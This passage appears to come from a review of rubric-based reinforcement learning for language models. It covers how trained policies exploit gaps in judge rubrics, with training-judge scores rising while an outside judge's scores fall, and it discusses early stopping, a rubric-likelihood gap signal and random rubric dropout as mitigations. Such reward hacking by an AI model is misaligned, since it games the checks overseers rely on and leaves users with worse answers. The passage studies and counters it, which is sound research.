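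This search can find only defects that the attacking model can produce and the judge can recognise. The method also requires each criterion to check one requirement, with no overlap between criteria. That makes verdicts easier, but it may discourage criteria for coherence or proportion, which depend on several parts of the answer at once.

### Limiting optimisation

Developers can also stop training before the policy has exploited every gap. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had a stronger outside judge score the policy every 20 steps. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the outside judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72 percent. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline. But both judges used the same criteria, so developers who compare their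 scores can detect bad measurement of those criteria and still miss a value the criteria omit.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers measure how likely those answers are with and without the rubric:

gap = average per token of log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt and rubric)

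A gap near zero means the policy already writes as if it had the rubric. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score, while the weak training judges' scores kept rising until the end or close to it. But the signal has the same limitation as the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

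Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to slow the exploitation by withholding a random part of the rubric at every step. They scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. Withholding about half of the criteria raised the outside judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. In science, the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. Withholding 60 percent in medicine did slightly worse than using the full rubric.

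Withholding criteria at random is less effective when they overlap. If two criteria reward the same shortcut and each is independently withheld 50 percent of the time, the shortcut goes unrewarded only 25 percent of the time. Withholding similar criteria together raises this to 50 percent, and it improved the results in both fields. However, neither method can add a criterion that is missing from the rubric.
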